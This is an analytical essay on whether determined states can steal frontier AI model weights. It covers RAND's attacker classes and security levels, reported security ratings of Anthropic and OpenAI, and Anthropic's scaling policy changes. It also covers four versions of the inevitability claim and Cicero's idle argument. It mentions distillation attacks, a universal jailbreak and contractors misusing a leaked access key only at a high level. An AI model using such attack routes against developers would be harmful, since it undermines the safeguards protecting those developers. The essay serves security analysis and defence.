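# Will Determined States Inevitably Steal Frontier AI Weights?

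## What would be stolen, by whom, and how well it is protected now

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the results are good. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model.

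Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies whose best models are among the most capable in the world. They sell access to their leading models but keep the weights private. Many people in AI policy and computer security believe that developers cannot stop a determined government from stealing the weights, whatever they do. Whether this is true affects important decisions, including how much a developer should spend on protection. Some people even conclude that developers may as well publish the weights, since spies will get them anyway.

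### Why a copy is as good as the original

A stolen copy of the weights is exact, so it performs as the original does. The developer still has its own set, so nothing goes missing. It may learn of the theft from traces in its logs, or it may never find out, and it cannot take the copy back.

When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can record their requests, block dangerous ones and close their accounts. The developer can do none of this when the model runs on a thief's own machines. The stolen model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but the thief can remove those refusals with further training.

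Much of the later debate uses the terms of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published by RAND, an American research organisation. The study focuses on weights rather than a developer's other assets because the weights file combines the results of everything expensive about a model: the computing, the data and the methods. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A rival who stole the weights would avoid the expense of rebuilding such a model.

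RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes) and expected them to grow. They are too large to email but fit on a few disk drives. Sending one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. RAND thinks the size helps defenders, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block.

### What the thief still needs

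According to RAND, a thief needs two things besides the weights. The first is computing power to run the model, which the study priced at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second is the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small and many engineers have to know it. A capable thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights file.

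A frontier model runs across many chips at once, so in practice a thief would also need software that does this efficiently, which takes skill to write. A thief who didn't steal that software would need engineers to write it or adapt what is public. This would probably only delay a state that has its own AI industry.

The scale of use matters more. At RAND's price of about $5 per million tokens, an intelligence service can easily afford to have a few hundred analysts or hackers use a stolen model. But a government that wants to run the model across its economy, or use thousands of copies for AI research, needs data centres full of advanced chips, which it doesn't get by stealing the weights.

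### Algorithmic secrets and paid access

A spy inside a frontier developer might want the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, rather than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND study to this knowledge. It cites an estimate that better methods alone halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

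Someone with a weights file can use one model, but someone who knows the method can build successive models if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had obtained the technique before publication would have had no model to run, but their side could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Weights can also reveal part of the method that produced them.

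Methods are also much harder to guard. A developer can keep weights on a small number of servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the best are short enough to explain in a casual conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit several routes to these secrets, including exposed passwords and careless former employees. A developer could therefore fail to protect its methods and still protect its weights, so the plentiful evidence that ideas leak out of AI companies is weak evidence that weights will.

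Customers who pay for access send requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between their programs and the developer's computers. They receive answers but never the weights file. A rival can still copy part of the model's capability by training its own model on those answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's complaint of September 2026 against Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories, which The Next Web reported in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), concerns copying through access, not stolen weights. RAND's list of attacks includes distillation because the study covers mimicry as well as theft, but the argument that theft is inevitable is about the file.

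Intruders can gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key. The key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not obtain any weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post about the company document of the same name.

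### Five classes of attacker

How hard the weights are to steal depends on who is trying. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. A system at a given security level (SL) should withstand attackers of the matching class.

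| Attacker class | Resources for one operation, up to roughly | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; hacker groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with little money but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
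| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, one year, $10 million, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

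The same state can appear in both of the table's state rows. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but mounts only a handful at OC5. A state's choice between the two levels depends on how much it wants the target, so the "determined state" of the inevitability argument is an OC5 attacker, or at least a state willing to become one to steal a particular model.

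The budgets can mislead because a state that already has a stock of unpublished software flaws and trained teams pays far less for its next operation than an outsider would pay to start from nothing. RAND gives this as a reason not to estimate security by what an attack would cost on the open market.

Defence against states also requires different kinds of measures. According to the experts' scores, eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no protection against these eight.

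### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 promise

A system at SL3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders. To reach this level, a developer reduces the number of people who can access the weights, requires them to use software that hinders copying, and adds two independent layers of security. SL3 does not guarantee protection against an intelligence agency that specifically targets the company.

A system at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state groups. At critical points, the developer relies on hardware rather than software, for example on devices that physically limit how fast data can leave the machines with the weights. The benchmark also includes four independent security layers and confidential computing, which shields data even while a processor is working on it. Most of the experts regarded confidential computing as an important next step, although it was not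 ready for production in mid-2024.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states, so even an SL5 system could still fail against some of them. Apart from the copies that serve users, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security. The software and hardware come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable supplier.

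RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that the full set of measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community." Nevo and colleagues wrote in their summary that developers could not yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. Developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years, or until about 2029 if the work had begun at once.

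Both statements describe the state of the art in 2024, and neither rules out SL5 permanently. Nevo and colleagues excluded from the SL5 benchmark any measure that depended on new research or whose feasibility was unknown. The obstacle they describe is therefore years of expensive engineering, with a loss of speed and convenience that a commercial company may not accept.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed widely about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others maintained that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND does not report how many held each view. The levels are informed estimates based on expert judgement and past attacks against other kinds of target, not on trials in which a state's best team attacks a finished SL4 or SL5 system.

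### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) retells the same article and adds that the companies' defences may work against criminals but could fall short against skilled government hackers. A former White House official who has studied both companies gave much the same rating on the record.

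"At or just below SL3" is best read as the opinion of well-placed people, because it is unclear who carried out the assessments or how. RAND also offered the benchmarks as guidance, not as a standard that an auditor could use to certify a company.

Anthropic's own documents support the same conclusion, and they deserve more trust on this point because a company has little reason to make its security look worse than it is. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of its models, defined a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company first put this standard into effect when it released Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and is different from RAND's SL3. Under the policy text that defined it, ASL-3 is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees.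 It covers state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques, and it excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. As the policy defines them, those protections do not cover a state that assembles a new chain of zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) to use against the company, or one that recruits a skilled employee. One would expect a determined state to use these methods.

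Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). According to the account in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the appendix on weight security lists ten controls and again excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains. Anthropic reportedly adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar. Mehta also reports the admission about Anthropic's own defences, but not the remark about other developers. That remark calls for some caution, because Anthropic does not fully know its rivals' security and a company that falls short has an interest in believing that everyone else does too.

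On the blog's reading, Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to become harder. It is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and AI is making attackers more capable faster than defences mature. The company's efforts against distillation also make the weights a more attractive target, because they make it harder to copy a model through paid access.

If the ratings are roughly right, the two companies are about one level below what RAND recommends for defending against a routine state operation and two levels below what it recommends for a top-priority one.

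### No confirmed theft so far

Despite these gaps, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That date is a year before the Financial Times report, so the finding does not cover the events of 2026.

Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irretrievably. It cites a language model from Meta, which appeared online in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both files got out through people the company had given access, without a break-in by a state. The cases do confirm that a developer cannot retrieve a model once it has leaked.

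A theft could have occurred without being confirmed, since a state that stole a model would want to keep it secret, and the developer, if it knew, might too. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against frequent, clumsy thefts, because some of those would probably have come to light, but it is very little evidence against a rare, careful one. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders that capable remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

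## What "inevitable" can mean: strong and weak versions of the claim

People who expect states to steal frontier weights can point to several reasons at once. Put together as a single argument, the reasons run roughly like this:

1. The attack surface, meaning everything an attacker could try to get in through, is too broad for any company to secure.
2. Too many people have access to the weights, and a spy agency needs to recruit, coerce or impersonate only one of them.
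3. Engineering moves too fast. Developers change their systems constantly, and their security teams cannot check every change in time.
4. The business depends on outsiders, such as cloud companies, chip makers and contractors, whose security the developer does not control.
5. States have stolen comparable secrets before.
6. The prize is valuable enough to justify any effort.
7. Therefore a determined state will steal the weights.

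Premises 1 to 4 describe how AI companies work now. A company could, in principle, give fewer people access, slow its engineering or rely on fewer suppliers. So even if every premise is true, the conclusion holds only for companies that carry on roughly as they are. The stronger conclusion, that a state will steal the weights whatever the developer does, also requires the premise that no company could fix these weaknesses and still compete at the frontier. This premise is easy to leave out and harder to defend than the others.

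### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls theft inevitable may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A determined state will obtain the weights however well the developer defends them | A defence that a developer can actually run and that usually holds against such a state |
| Conditional | A determined state will obtain the weights if security stays near its present level | Determined states failing against present security |
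| At-least-one | Some frontier developer will lose weights to a state within a stated period | The period ending without a theft |
| Capability | A top-tier state could obtain the weights if it made this a priority | Top-tier states lacking the means, even at full effort |

The strong claim implies the conditional one, because present security is one of the possible defences, but the conditional claim does not imply the strong one. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most AI companies at only level 2 or 3 on RAND's scale but describes the problem as tractable, given enough investment and a partnership with government.

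RAND's view that developers cannot yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states is conditional too. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* attributes almost the same view to "some experts". Both versions apply only to the present, to systems on the internet and to defences already on the market. Without those conditions, the view becomes the strong claim, which some of RAND's interviewees made but RAND did not.

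The at-least-one claim is the only unconditional forecast of the four. The other three concern what would or could happen if a state tried hard enough. Someone could accept those three and still expect no theft this decade because they believe no state will think the weights worth the risk.

The word "could" in the capability claim is vague without a probability of success. A burglar could rob a house whether he would succeed one time in three or every time. RAND gives feasibility scores for 38 methods of attack, but each score reflects the chance that a single operation manages one step of a theft, usually against an average technology company with SL1 security. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would be willing to run the risk. High scores are therefore weak evidence about a state's chances against SL4 or SL5. But a state that makes many attempts has a better chance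 than the score for one operation suggests.

### What a testable version has to specify

Each of the four claims is true or false only once someone specifies the state, the developer, the model, the deadline, the security in place and the cost.

"A state" could be China, North Korea or the developer's own government, which may not need to steal the weights if it has legal power over the company. RAND mostly assumes foreign spies working in secret, and warns that companies have a much harder time protecting themselves in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

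The choice of developer matters because a state that would accept any frontier model can target the least protected company. A deadline matters because, without one, no number of years without a theft could count against the claim. A very distant deadline makes the claim less useful, since today's models will be obsolete long before then.

A prediction that security will fail has to specify the protections it covers, because the meaning of a security label can change. In May 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 standard about a week before announcing ASL-3 protections. The new text no longer required the company to be able to stop weight theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was unsure, because outsiders did not know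 what share of employees it covered. The change also altered what it would mean to predict that an insider would defeat ASL-3 security.

The phrase "any effort" in premise 6 is a problem because it sets no limit on what a state might do. RAND's list of attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeover. If a determined state is one that would invade a country to get a model, the strong claim is close to true by definition, but it is no longer about computer security. A more useful version would set a limit, such as a covert operation within the budget of up to $1 billion that RAND assigns to a top-priority attack.

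A complete claim might read "Chinese intelligence will covertly copy the full weights of OpenAI's most capable model before the end of 2031, if OpenAI's security stays near SL3." People could reasonably bet on that, but the bet might be hard to settle because a successful thief would keep quiet. They would have to agree in advance whether only a publicly confirmed theft counts.

### How secure is "state-proof"?

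Two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, tried to specify some of these variables. In a discussion of *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a post about AI that makes AI research ten times faster, one argued that developers of such AI would need "state proof" security. The other, who had worked in formal security, replied that no such thing exists.

The first commenter then defined security as state-proof if even a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would probably (80 to 90%) fail over two years. The sceptic took "top priority" to mean one of the three highest priorities of the entire Chinese state, comparable to its own survival. The first commenter had meant one of China's three most prioritised cyberattacks of the year, which corresponds to RAND's OC5. The sceptic accepted the correction but still thought it unreasonable to expect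 anyone to protect "a file that's in use" against such an attack for two years.

The words "in use" matter because a developer could keep an unused file on a disconnected drive in a vault, but a working model has to sit on machines that receive requests and send back answers. A popular model sits on many such machines.

We can convert the definition into a yearly risk and compare it with a forecast that sounds like inevitability, such as a 90% chance of theft within five years. If the risk is the same every year and the developer avoids theft in any one year with probability *s*, it avoids theft for all five years with probability *s*⁵. Under the forecast, *s*⁵ is 10%, so *s* is about 63% and the yearly risk of theft is about 37%. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

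| | Risk over one year | Risk over two years | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-proof, stricter end (90% chance of failure over two years) | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| State-proof, looser end (80% chance of failure over two years) | 11% | 20% | 43% |
| Forecast of 90% within five years | 37% | 60% | 90% |

Even a developer with state-proof security would have roughly a 25% to 40% chance of losing its weights over five years of constant top-priority attack. A sceptic who denies that a developer can reach 80% protection is claiming only that the two-year risk is above 20%. That risk could be 25% or 30%, which would be alarming, but few people would call theft inevitable at those odds.

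The risk will not stay constant, because both attackers and defenders improve. The definition also assumes that China is already making the effort, whereas a forecast of at least one theft has to include the chance that nobody tries. If there is only a 70% chance that any state makes a serious attempt in the next five years, the chance of a theft in that time cannot be higher than 70%, however weak the defences are.

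The sceptic made two arguments. One, a technical argument, was that no measures, including RAND's, would provide the required protection, short of never creating the model. This is the strong claim, and the sceptic offered little support for it beyond professional judgement and the complaint that RAND had left out many standard spying techniques.

In the other part, which was about people, the sceptic thought that developers needed measures like RAND's but would never adopt them, because they would not accept cutting the weights off from outside networks or restricting suppliers. In the sceptic's experience, organisations that refuse such demands usually adopt a "deeply inadequate substitute" instead. This part of the argument supports only the conditional claim, but it has better outside backing. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, also called for isolation,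 stronger supply-chain controls and tighter limits on employee access, and that such measures could slow the development of models.

### What counts as stealing the weights

If a state steals a model two generations behind the developer's best, a loosely worded at-least-one claim comes true, because the weights came from a frontier developer. But the old model may do little to help a rival catch up, particularly if free models have already overtaken it. It could still be dangerous if it can help someone build a weapon. For a claim about the race between states, it makes sense to count only models that were among the most capable in the world at the time of the theft.

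Stealing weights a week before public release fits the definition of theft, but how much the thief gains depends on what the developer is releasing. If the developer is about to publish the weights for anyone to download, the thief gains a week. RAND leaves published models out of its study because guarding one copy is pointless when everyone can have another. If the developer is only about to sell access, the theft is as serious as any other, because the thief gains lasting possession of a file that customers would never have received.

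A partial copy is harder to judge. A language model computes through a long series of layers, and having half of the layers does not give a thief half of the model's capability. The thief might be able to train replacements for the missing layers, at some cost. A reasonable test is whether the thief can run the model at close to its original quality without extensive retraining. A compressed copy that works nearly as well as the original would pass, but a few scattered fragments would not.

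A distilled imitation of a model does not count as stolen weights, even when the copying is deliberate and very large. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in this way. If distillation counted as stealing weights, the question of inevitability would already be partly settled, but the debate would then be about controlling customers, and securing the weights file would not help.

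Finally, a state might take a complete copy and never use it, perhaps because it lacks the chips or wants to keep the copy in reserve. This counts as theft because the developer has lost control of the file and the state could decide to use it later. Predicting harm therefore requires estimating what the thief would do with the copy, as well as how likely the theft is.

### The idle argument

In *On Fate* (available in Latin and English at Logic Museum), the Roman writer Cicero describes a version of the thought that defence is pointless because the outcome is already settled, which ancient philosophers discussed. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, calling one won't help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

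Philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing all their life. Cicero adds that it works just as well if one replaces "fate has decided that you will recover" with "it has always been true that you will recover". The argument is therefore relevant to anyone who is confident about the future, including people who do not believe in fate.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied by distinguishing simple facts from complex ones. He considered "Socrates will die on that day" simple, because the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius will have a son, Oedipus" is complex, because Laius cannot have a son without sleeping with a woman. Similarly, it would be silly to say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia "whether or not he has an opponent". Chrysippus thought that recovery could depend on a doctor in the same way. If you are going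 to recover because a doctor treats you, then both the doctor's visit and the recovery are fated.

Not everyone accepted this. Another philosopher, Carneades, argued instead that some things are in our power and that fate therefore cannot control everything. *Fate and Free Will*, an essay on Stoicism, quotes a modern objection by the scholar Keith Seddon that if earlier causes also made you call the doctor, it is hard to see how you chose freely. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the idle argument as a real problem for the Stoics. But these disputes are about free will, and the treatment can still be what cures the patient whether or not the patient chooses it freely.

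Even if a state will steal the weights, it does not follow that it would do so whatever the developer did. The theft may be very likely precisely because the developer will probably not do enough to prevent it. The idle argument about AI depends on this faulty inference. It holds that a state either will or will not steal the weights, whether or not the developer pays for better security, so the developer should save its money. By the same reasoning, the spies need not try to steal the weights, since they too will either get them or not.

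Chrysippus's reply does not refute the strong claim. Someone who makes that claim treats the theft as a simple fact, like the day of Socrates's death, and might be right. But a confident forecast is not enough to establish the claim. They would need to compare the chance of theft under present security with the chance under the best security a developer could run. If a determined state's chances were 90% and 88%, the strong claim would be roughly correct. If they were 90% and 30%, it would be false, even though the forecast of theft under present security was sound.

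Suppose the true risk of theft is 90% without better security and 30% with it, but a company's directors believe it is 90% whatever they do. They see no reason to pay for better security, so the risk stays at 90% and a state probably steals the weights. The theft then seems to confirm that the spending would have been wasted. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) makes the general point that people persuaded by the idle argument may fall into inaction.

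The LessWrong sceptic came close to this position, though with a better argument. They called it "fundamentally futile" to try to convince the important companies, and leaned towards preparing for what happens after a theft. That prediction about the companies may be fair, but it becomes more likely to come true if everyone who could press them to improve gives up because of it. By contrast, according to Mehta, the former US deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger said the companies "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to.

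Predictions of theft can also frighten companies into working harder on security, and nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Companies do change what they spend on defence. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that AI companies are recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. These recruits may know how state spies work, which RAND considers essential for a security team at SL4, but hiring them does not by itself isolate the weights or reduce the number of people with access to the weights.

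## Who says theft cannot be stopped, and what exactly they claim

Anthropic, former employees of AI companies, people who work on defences and former US security officials have warned that states can steal frontier weights. Most of them make the conditional claim or the capability claim, and then call for stronger defences. Hardly any say that no defence would work.

### Why Anthropic will not promise to keep states out

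Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require safeguards that matched a model's capabilities. If a model reached a specified capability level before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment until they were. Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for its most capable future models, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, equate the next security standard with RAND's SL4, which should stop most routine state operations.

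Anthropic gave up this approach in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and protection against states is now a recommendation. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once their models could greatly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic itself promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers.

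Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement on the same day. It said that stronger safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and as an illustration it quoted RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible". The qualifiers "without collective action" and "currently" make this weaker than a claim that nobody can keep a determined state out. RAND made its judgement in 2024, and Anthropic repeated it almost two years later without saying whether anything had changed.

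Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stopped to build protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This supports the premise that people who argue that theft is inevitable tend to leave out, that no company could fix its weaknesses and still compete, but it doesn't show that the weaknesses are unfixable.

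Anthropic promises to act alone in one situation. If it has a model that could dramatically speed up research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. That promise would make little sense if the company thought no delay could make the weights safe enough.

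Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy according to Williams and Freund, argued, writing for himself, that protecting weights from the best-resourced states would require extreme measures that a fast-moving AI company could not adopt any time soon. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection within about two years except to pause development, perhaps for years, or to restrict the use of models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposed doing either, but he did not say that doing so would achieve nothing.

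Even a developer that followed Anthropic's recommendation might not stop a determined state. Anthropic wants developers of research-automating models to show that stealing the weights would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, "including those backed by top-tier states". Yet RAND defines SL4 as meant to stop routine state operations, and only SL5 as meant to stop top-priority ones. Anthropic partly addresses this gap by saying developers need to defend only against attackers outside a credible international safety regime. If the main rivals joined such a regime and kept to it, weaker security might be enough, but the solution would be political rather than technical.

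Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because RAND's statement helped it justify dropping an expensive commitment. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, concluded that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments while keeping its existing protections. They largely accepted the argument about competition, but thought a company that believed this argument should press harder for regulation. They also pointed out that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had become dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

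Later versions have not restored the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the SL4 recommendation, and Anthropic still refuses to follow it unconditionally. Anthropic (2026) did report in April, on its page of policy updates, that it had launched the moonshot research projects.

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 in May 2025 because it thought theft by them mattered little to the main danger ASL-3 was designed to address. In the policy's list of changes, the company described that danger as many people getting access to an unguarded model and using it to make weapons. It considered them more likely to get access through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and it thought few employees would be capable of stealing the weights anyway. This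 explanation doesn't address whether a company could prevent insider theft, so it isn't an admission that nobody can. It also doesn't apply to a state that wants the model for itself, because such a state needs only one copy.

### Aschenbrenner's warning against fatalism

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, within a few years. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he warned that on their current course the companies were handing AGI's key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He thought they could barely resist amateurs, let alone Chinese intelligence at full effort.

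The phrase "on the current course" makes this claim conditional. In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner reports a stronger claim from someone he calls a high-level security expert working in the field. The expert estimated that even if private companies undertook a crash security programme, China would still probably be able to steal the weights of an AGI if this was its top priority. Getting the probability down to single digits would, in the expert's view, more or less require a government project.

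The expert's estimate is close to the strong claim for private companies but contradicts it in general, since by that estimate a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%. The estimate is also hard to use, because Aschenbrenner doesn't name the expert, explain the reasoning or say what period the probability covers. A 9% risk each year would add up to almost 40% over five years.

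Aschenbrenner himself wrote that the size of the task "shouldn't lead to fatalism". He believed that China had not yet grasped how important AGI would be and so was not trying its hardest. American companies only had to keep their defences ahead of the effort China was actually making. He thought they could probably withstand ordinary economic espionage alone if they adopted the practices of secretive hedge funds, but would need the government's help as the attacks grew more serious.

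Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security would slow companies down. Suppose strict measures slowed American developers by 10%. A company that adopted them alone might lose to its rivals, but if every company adopted them, the country would keep 90% of its progress to itself instead of sharing everything with China. Anthropic described the same competition problem two years later. They drew different but compatible conclusions. Aschenbrenner concluded that the government should step in, and Anthropic concluded that it could not commit itself alone.

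Some of his most confident predictions were about methods rather than weights. He forecast that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He considered the weights of the time much less important, and wrote that stealing GPT-4 without knowing how to build it would do little for China. Anyone who cites him as predicting that China would soon steal frontier weights is therefore combining two separate predictions.

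Aschenbrenner has a stake in these views, since he later founded an AI investment firm, and the essay's urgency depends on AGI arriving soon. As evidence of what attackers can do, he lists many successes by intelligence agencies and other hackers, such as breaking into iPhones without the owner clicking anything. The list supports the capability claim, but because it contains only successes, it doesn't show how often a well-defended target holds out. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading the companies' research and code every night.

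In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner also reports that Google DeepMind admitted to being at level 0 on its own security scale, which ran from 0 to 4. He estimated from DeepMind's comparison of that scale with RAND's levels that a company would need level 4 to have even "a shot" at resisting a priority effort by the most capable states. The rating describes DeepMind's security in 2024, not the best it could achieve.

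### The people working on defences

The speaker who called weight security tractable in a February 2024 talk had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and by then ran a non-profit that demonstrates the dangers of AI to policymakers. He said that advanced states can compromise almost any target, but have to choose their targets with some care. Each time they use a zero-day, somebody may notice and fix the flaw, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars.

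This is a claim about capability, and the speaker added a condition, saying that states would be able to steal the weights of frontier models unless something changed. He went further when he said, "In fact, I expect it has already happened," meaning that he expected at least one such theft had occurred. He offered no specific case, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* later found no confirmed cases.

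He was optimistic because defenders would not need a scientific breakthrough. Engineers already know how to secure many individual parts of an AI company's systems, and phones have become much harder to break into since manufacturers gave them separate security chips. He described the obstacles as money and incentives. He guessed that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid it at a disadvantage. Commercial motives might lead developers to reach SL3 and some of them to reach SL4, but he thought SL5 was very unlikely without heavy government involvement.

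He argued for involving the government partly because only a state can show a developer what a state attack is like. Companies normally test their defences by hiring people to attack them, but these testers are less skilled than the best state teams and cannot legally do everything that spies do, such as threatening an engineer at a supplier. He did not want to hand the whole job to the government, because many of the best defenders work at technology companies and he feared giving one government sole control of such powerful technology.

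In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart described the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that she leads with Phil Reiner (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). It aims to give American AI companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years. She called the work "really, really hard" and said they were probably about three years late, "but it's not over yet".

Thiergart gives more specific reasons than most for thinking theft hard to stop. She argues that companies do not have time to move their supply chains to the United States. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and the US security clearance system is too slow for the industry. Dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre in the desert. She therefore wants new controls that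 make up for these limits, and much simpler computer systems that give an attacker fewer ways in.

She also left open whether a company could continue to serve a model at SL5, which matters a great deal for the strong claim. If SL5 protected only models that nobody outside the company uses, a developer could keep its most dangerous model safe but would have to give up selling it. The claim that nobody can protect a frontier model would then hold only for commercial models.

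Thiergart leads the project and would be expected to believe it can succeed, so her optimism is weak evidence that SL5 is feasible. Her account of the difficulties deserves more weight. She also offered a fallback goal, since even an effort that falls short of SL5 can make attacks much more expensive. An attacker with a limited number of top-priority operations might then choose another target.

### Two former officials

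The former officials quoted by the Financial Times in December 2026 made narrower claims. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, had studied security practices at Anthropic and OpenAI and said that the companies were not fully at SL3. Mehta quotes her as saying this was "well below what you need" to keep out a skilled state attacker such as China. Her statement supports the capability claim for present defences, but it also implies that some level of security would be adequate.

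Rosen wanted the US government to give the companies classified assessments of the threats they face, along with specialist help. She is now research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to newmoney's Greek summary of the article. A policy institute has some interest in problems that call for policy, though this doesn't make her assessment wrong. The same summary notes that the ratings measure how well the systems would resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

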